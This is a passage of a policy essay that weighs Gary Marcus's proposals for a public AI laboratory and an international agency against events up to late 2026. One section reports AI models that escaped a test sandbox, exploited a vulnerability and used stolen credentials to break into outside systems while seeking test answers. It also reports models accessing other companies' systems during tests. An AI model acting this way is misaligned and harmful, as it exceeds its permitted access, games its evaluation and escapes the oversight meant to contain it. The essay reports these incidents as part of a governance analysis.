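Other people have made the choice that Marcus avoided. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) wants "middle powers", countries that can't match the United States or China alone, to work together to catch up with the leading models. They would also expand the non-profit that provides web access worldwide to open models such as Apertus, which Swiss public institutions built. Yann LeCun, Marcus's opponent in the debates of 2017, has gone further. In a speech defending open-source AI, he promoted Tapestry, a global consortium that would train a shared model for every nation (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*).

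*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that open-source AI will not become a public good unless public institutions step in. For example, a village clinic that can't afford the hardware to run a free model gains little from downloading it, so web access may help more.

The Centre for Future Generations would protect more of its laboratory's work. Its European CERN for AI would collaborate openly with universities and companies on some projects but also have in-house teams, partly for security. The first members would be European Union and European Economic Area countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Others might join later in tiers, so that the laboratory could grow without exposing sensitive technology. Countries outside the tiers would have access only to what the members chose to release. The plan also relies on some income from technology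 licences, which would be hard to sell if the laboratory gave everything away.

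## Have events supported the reasons Marcus gave?

Marcus gave four main reasons for a new institution: companies would neglect or fail at the hardest problems, they would own whatever they did achieve, their safety work would fall short, and governments would not coordinate without a new body. Events up to December 2026 have given the most support to the reason about safety work and the least to the one about the hardest problems.

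### Navier–Stokes and the hospital

By mid-September 2026 OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

This is hard to reconcile with what Marcus said in 2017. He thought companies chose problems by what they could sell, and understanding turbulence does not help a company sell advertising. The prize money is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, but proving a famous theorem is good publicity for its model, an incentive that Marcus overlooked. That incentive favours glamorous problems, so it would not lead a company to spend years compiling the medical knowledge base he wanted.

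Marcus was also wrong about how far existing methods would go. Large language models are at the core of the systems that produced the recent mathematics. He can claim some credit where such a model works with a proof checker, a symbolic program that verifies each step, because that is close to the hybrid he recommended. But companies built these hybrids without a public laboratory.

Writing proofs is also very different from the medical work Marcus had in mind. A mathematician can check a proof line by line and discard it if it fails, with little lost. To check a machine's summary of 50 drug trials, somebody has to reread the trials, and a doctor who acts on a wrong summary may harm a patient. A system that is right nine times out of ten could therefore be an excellent research tool for mathematicians but unsafe in a hospital.

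Current models can usually find the control group in a paper, which was part of the test Marcus set in 2021. He now objects that they are unreliable. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he calls language models "often spectacularly correct" but at other times, unpredictably, "bafflingly wrong". Unreliability is a fair worry in medicine, but it is a weak argument that companies will neglect the problem, since hospitals and drug makers would pay well for a system they could trust.

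### The theorem is free, the model is not

Marcus's early fears about ownership were mainly about patents. Nobody can patent a theorem, and any mathematician may build on OpenAI's proof. But OpenAI has kept the model that found the proof to itself, and says this model is significantly more capable than the best one it sells.

That gap is one reason the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026) wants governments to pay for frontier AI systems for academic research, with a simple interface and a great deal of public computing power. He made the proposal in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. Every researcher would get basic access for free. Those who needed more, for instance to run many AI agents at once, would apply for it, as astronomers apply for telescope time.

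Koukoulopoulos gives four reasons. Researchers handle confidential data and need to know who is accountable if it leaks. They also type unpublished ideas into these systems and need a guarantee that the ideas won't turn up in someone else's results. Companies value speed and spectacle, while science also needs careful checking, proper credit and people who understand the result. Finally, the strongest models are available only to a few researchers whom the companies employ or select.

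As an example of the damage, Koukoulopoulos cites Julia Stadlmann, who worked for two years on the gaps between prime numbers and improved the record for the first time in more than a decade. AI-assisted efforts beat her result within days. Koukoulopoulos does not want anyone to withhold the better result, but he worries about what happens to young scientists if this becomes normal.

He cites the controversies over Navier–Stokes and over non-sofic groups, a topic in algebra, to support his second reason. He argues that even the possibility that an AI system has reused someone's unpublished work can seriously undermine researchers' trust.

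Koukoulopoulos and Marcus both distrust private control and want a public alternative, but Marcus thought companies would leave the great problems unsolved, whereas Koukoulopoulos worries about how quickly companies are solving them. Marcus also wanted one mission and a different kind of AI, while Koukoulopoulos wants today's kind to be available for whatever question a scientist brings, so his plan doesn't require researchers to agree on a goal. It is also closer to the real CERN, where visiting teams use a machine they could not afford themselves.

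His first two reasons don't require a new institution. A university could protect its data by running an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 on its own computers. The fourth reason is stronger because scientists can't use a contract or a download to get access to a model that its owner has not released. But a public system would solve that problem only if governments could keep up with the companies' spending. Canada has committed C$2 billion to AI computing over five years, which would be a small first part of the money needed.

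### Out of the sandbox

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing software. According to Fortune (2026), the models found a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huxiu's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026) explains that they were looking for the answers to their test.

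On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had accessed the systems of three companies during tests. Meta and Google have reported similar episodes, according to *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control* (Landymore, 2026).

These cases resemble one of the failures Marcus listed in October 2023, that no AI system could reliably anticipate the harm it might cause. Yann LeCun has argued instead that they mainly reflect engineering failures, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

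Marcus's premise holds whether the main problem was poorly secured tests or the models' judgement, since securing a test is part of safety work, but the remedy differs. A rule that testers must unplug dangerous models would have prevented the break-ins if poor security was the main problem, and an agency could write such a rule. If the main problem was the models' judgement, somebody has to do the research Marcus wanted his laboratory to do.

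The incidents helped push AI companies to promise safer practices, as Landymore reports, but the promises are weak. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others signed an accord at the White House. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, the accord is one page long and has no penalties or timetable, and Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign it. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

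OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also been planning a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the US government may permit it. Brokers take their regulator seriously because the law requires them to join and a government commission supervises it, and an AI version would need similar backing.

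Some of the best support for Marcus comes from people who work at AI companies. On 28 July more than 1,100 of these employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist and several founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international mechanism for controlling the pace of frontier AI. According to Huxiu, no company wants to slow down first and lose its advantage. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause, but that the companies wanted the option of one. If the people doing the work believe competition prevents them from slowing down when they should, more safety research inside each company will not be enough.

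### What governments have built

Governments have created several new bodies since Marcus and Reuel's essay. The UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts summarise the evidence in annual reports but cannot test a model or tell a government what to do.

A network of national AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024, helps government testers compare their methods. It has no authority over companies, and politics can hinder its members' work. Until October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's institute early access to their models, according to Reuters.

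Together, the panel and the network already do part of the work Marcus and Reuel intended for the IAAI. In their essay, they proposed no inspection powers or budget for the IAAI, so it is not clear that it would have been stronger than the panel and the network in those respects.

The European Union has gone much further in law. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the Act was enough to deal with the risk of rogue AI. The Act doesn't cover a model that a company sells only outside the EU, but few large companies would give up the European market.

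The EU is also spending on shared research. Its plans include RAISE, a programme to support AI in science, and up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres. Koukoulopoulos puts the public money for the gigafactories at up to €10 billion, with at least €20 billion more expected to follow. The total is roughly what the Centre for Future Generations thinks a CERN for AI would cost in its first three years. But the money would go to several sites with no common mission, so Europe could spend that much and still not have the laboratory Marcus proposed.

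Daws (2026) reports in *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research* that seventeen countries have also endorsed a shared agenda for AI in government research, covering access to data, computing and research integrity. These countries are coordinating without a new laboratory, although the agenda commits them to little.

On 22 September leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Marcus and Reuel did not say whether their proposed agency should have the power to verify compliance. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did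 not sign. OpenAI was promoting an American-led alternative at the same time, according to Linford (2026) in *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier*.

Marcus's fourth premise was therefore too strong. Governments can coordinate on evidence, testing methods and research without a single agency, and the EU can make binding rules for its own market. But governments have not agreed on binding rules that cover all the leading developers. The lack of an international body may not be the reason, because the countries that did not join the September statement could also decline to join the body it proposes.

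### The October letter

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body with a narrower job. It would set standards for containing AI models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents, to be made public eventually. Until it existed, they wanted developers to isolate these models from outside networks and accept independent oversight.

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but not LeCun. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) also names David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, who said the group drafted the letter after consulting people in AI and security. Neither that article nor the reports by Reuters and Landymore mention Marcus, but they name only a few of the 400 signatories, so his position on the letter is unconfirmed.

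The proposal resembles Marcus and Reuel's softer precedent, civil aviation, in which investigators share what they learn from accidents so that other airlines can avoid similar ones. It is easier to defend than the IAAI because it does not involve misinformation or limits on speech. An escaped agent is also easier to report than a biased answer because it is a fairly definite event. The main difficulty is getting a company to report an incident that nobody else has noticed.

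Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested a broader "technology stability board" that would regulate model testing and release, and collect incident reports.

### A boycott and a deal

Marcus's own demands that autumn were more immediate. On 9 September he called for a public boycott of generative AI and a pause in building, or at least deploying, AI that people cannot trust. He wanted developers' central aim to be determinism, meaning that a program follows its instructions the same way every time. He also wrote that he had lost faith in the US government. He had been optimistic when he testified in 2023, but nothing substantial had come to a vote.

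He worried about catastrophes such as engineered pathogens, attacks on infrastructure and wars started or worsened by disinformation, and did not base his case on a fear of extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), published the next day, he argued that a decade of talk about extinction had mostly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful.

On the day of the White House accord, Marcus told PBS News that companies could not be left to regulate themselves (*Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). A week later, he warned that AI would cost lives and asked for more regulation (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026).

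Marcus renewed his call for a CERN for AI in July, but he gave neither the laboratory nor the agency much prominence that autumn. His essay of 24 October, *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), mentions neither. He may not have changed his mind, since a laboratory takes years and needs the governments he had stopped trusting, whereas a boycott can start immediately. He did repeat one part of his July plan in September, a deal with China.

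### Washington and Beijing

Rivalry between the United States and China may make such a deal impossible. An international body can do little about the most powerful models if the countries that build them stay out, and each has a reason to. President Trump says the United States must not lose its lead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. The two governments would therefore have to hold opposite beliefs about whether a limit preserved the American lead.

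Even if they found such a limit, each side would need to know that the other was keeping to it. That could mean letting a rival's inspectors into the data centres where it keeps its commercial and military secrets. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has already warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country's rise, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. Nuclear inspection is a weak precedent, because its inspectors work mainly in countries without nuclear weapons, while an AI treaty would have to bind the countries leading in AI.

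The reply is that rivals can make agreements without trusting each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Thorbecke would start more modestly, with each government able to see what the other fears and how it is responding, and with these talks kept separate from the trade dispute. Salib would have Washington threaten "throttling" to get a deal, but that could confirm Beijing's suspicion that the real aim is containment.

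Marcus answers that the AI race may not be worth running. In July he argued that the United States would not win it, and in September he quoted the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked how sure anyone was that China would build a dangerous system anyway. According to TechFeed's summary of the July essay, Marcus also appealed to Trump by arguing that a deal to make AI a public good could be his chance at the Nobel Peace Prize.

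The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk. According to the newsletter writer Prompt Guy (2026), in *US & China Just Agreed On Something*, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in September that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would require little of either country. Both would gain from an early warning, whichever is ahead in AI, because an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in one country can break into a bank in the other.

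Rivalry is therefore a strong objection, at least for now, to an agency with inspectors in both countries' laboratories, but a much weaker one to a registry of incidents. It is also a weaker objection to a CERN for AI, which could start without either country. CERN itself began with 12 European states. Koukoulopoulos sees an opportunity in the growing ties between the EU and Canada, which could found a laboratory together. They would still need chips, and most of the best are American designs, so the US government would keep the leverage that Altman described to the Senate in 2023.
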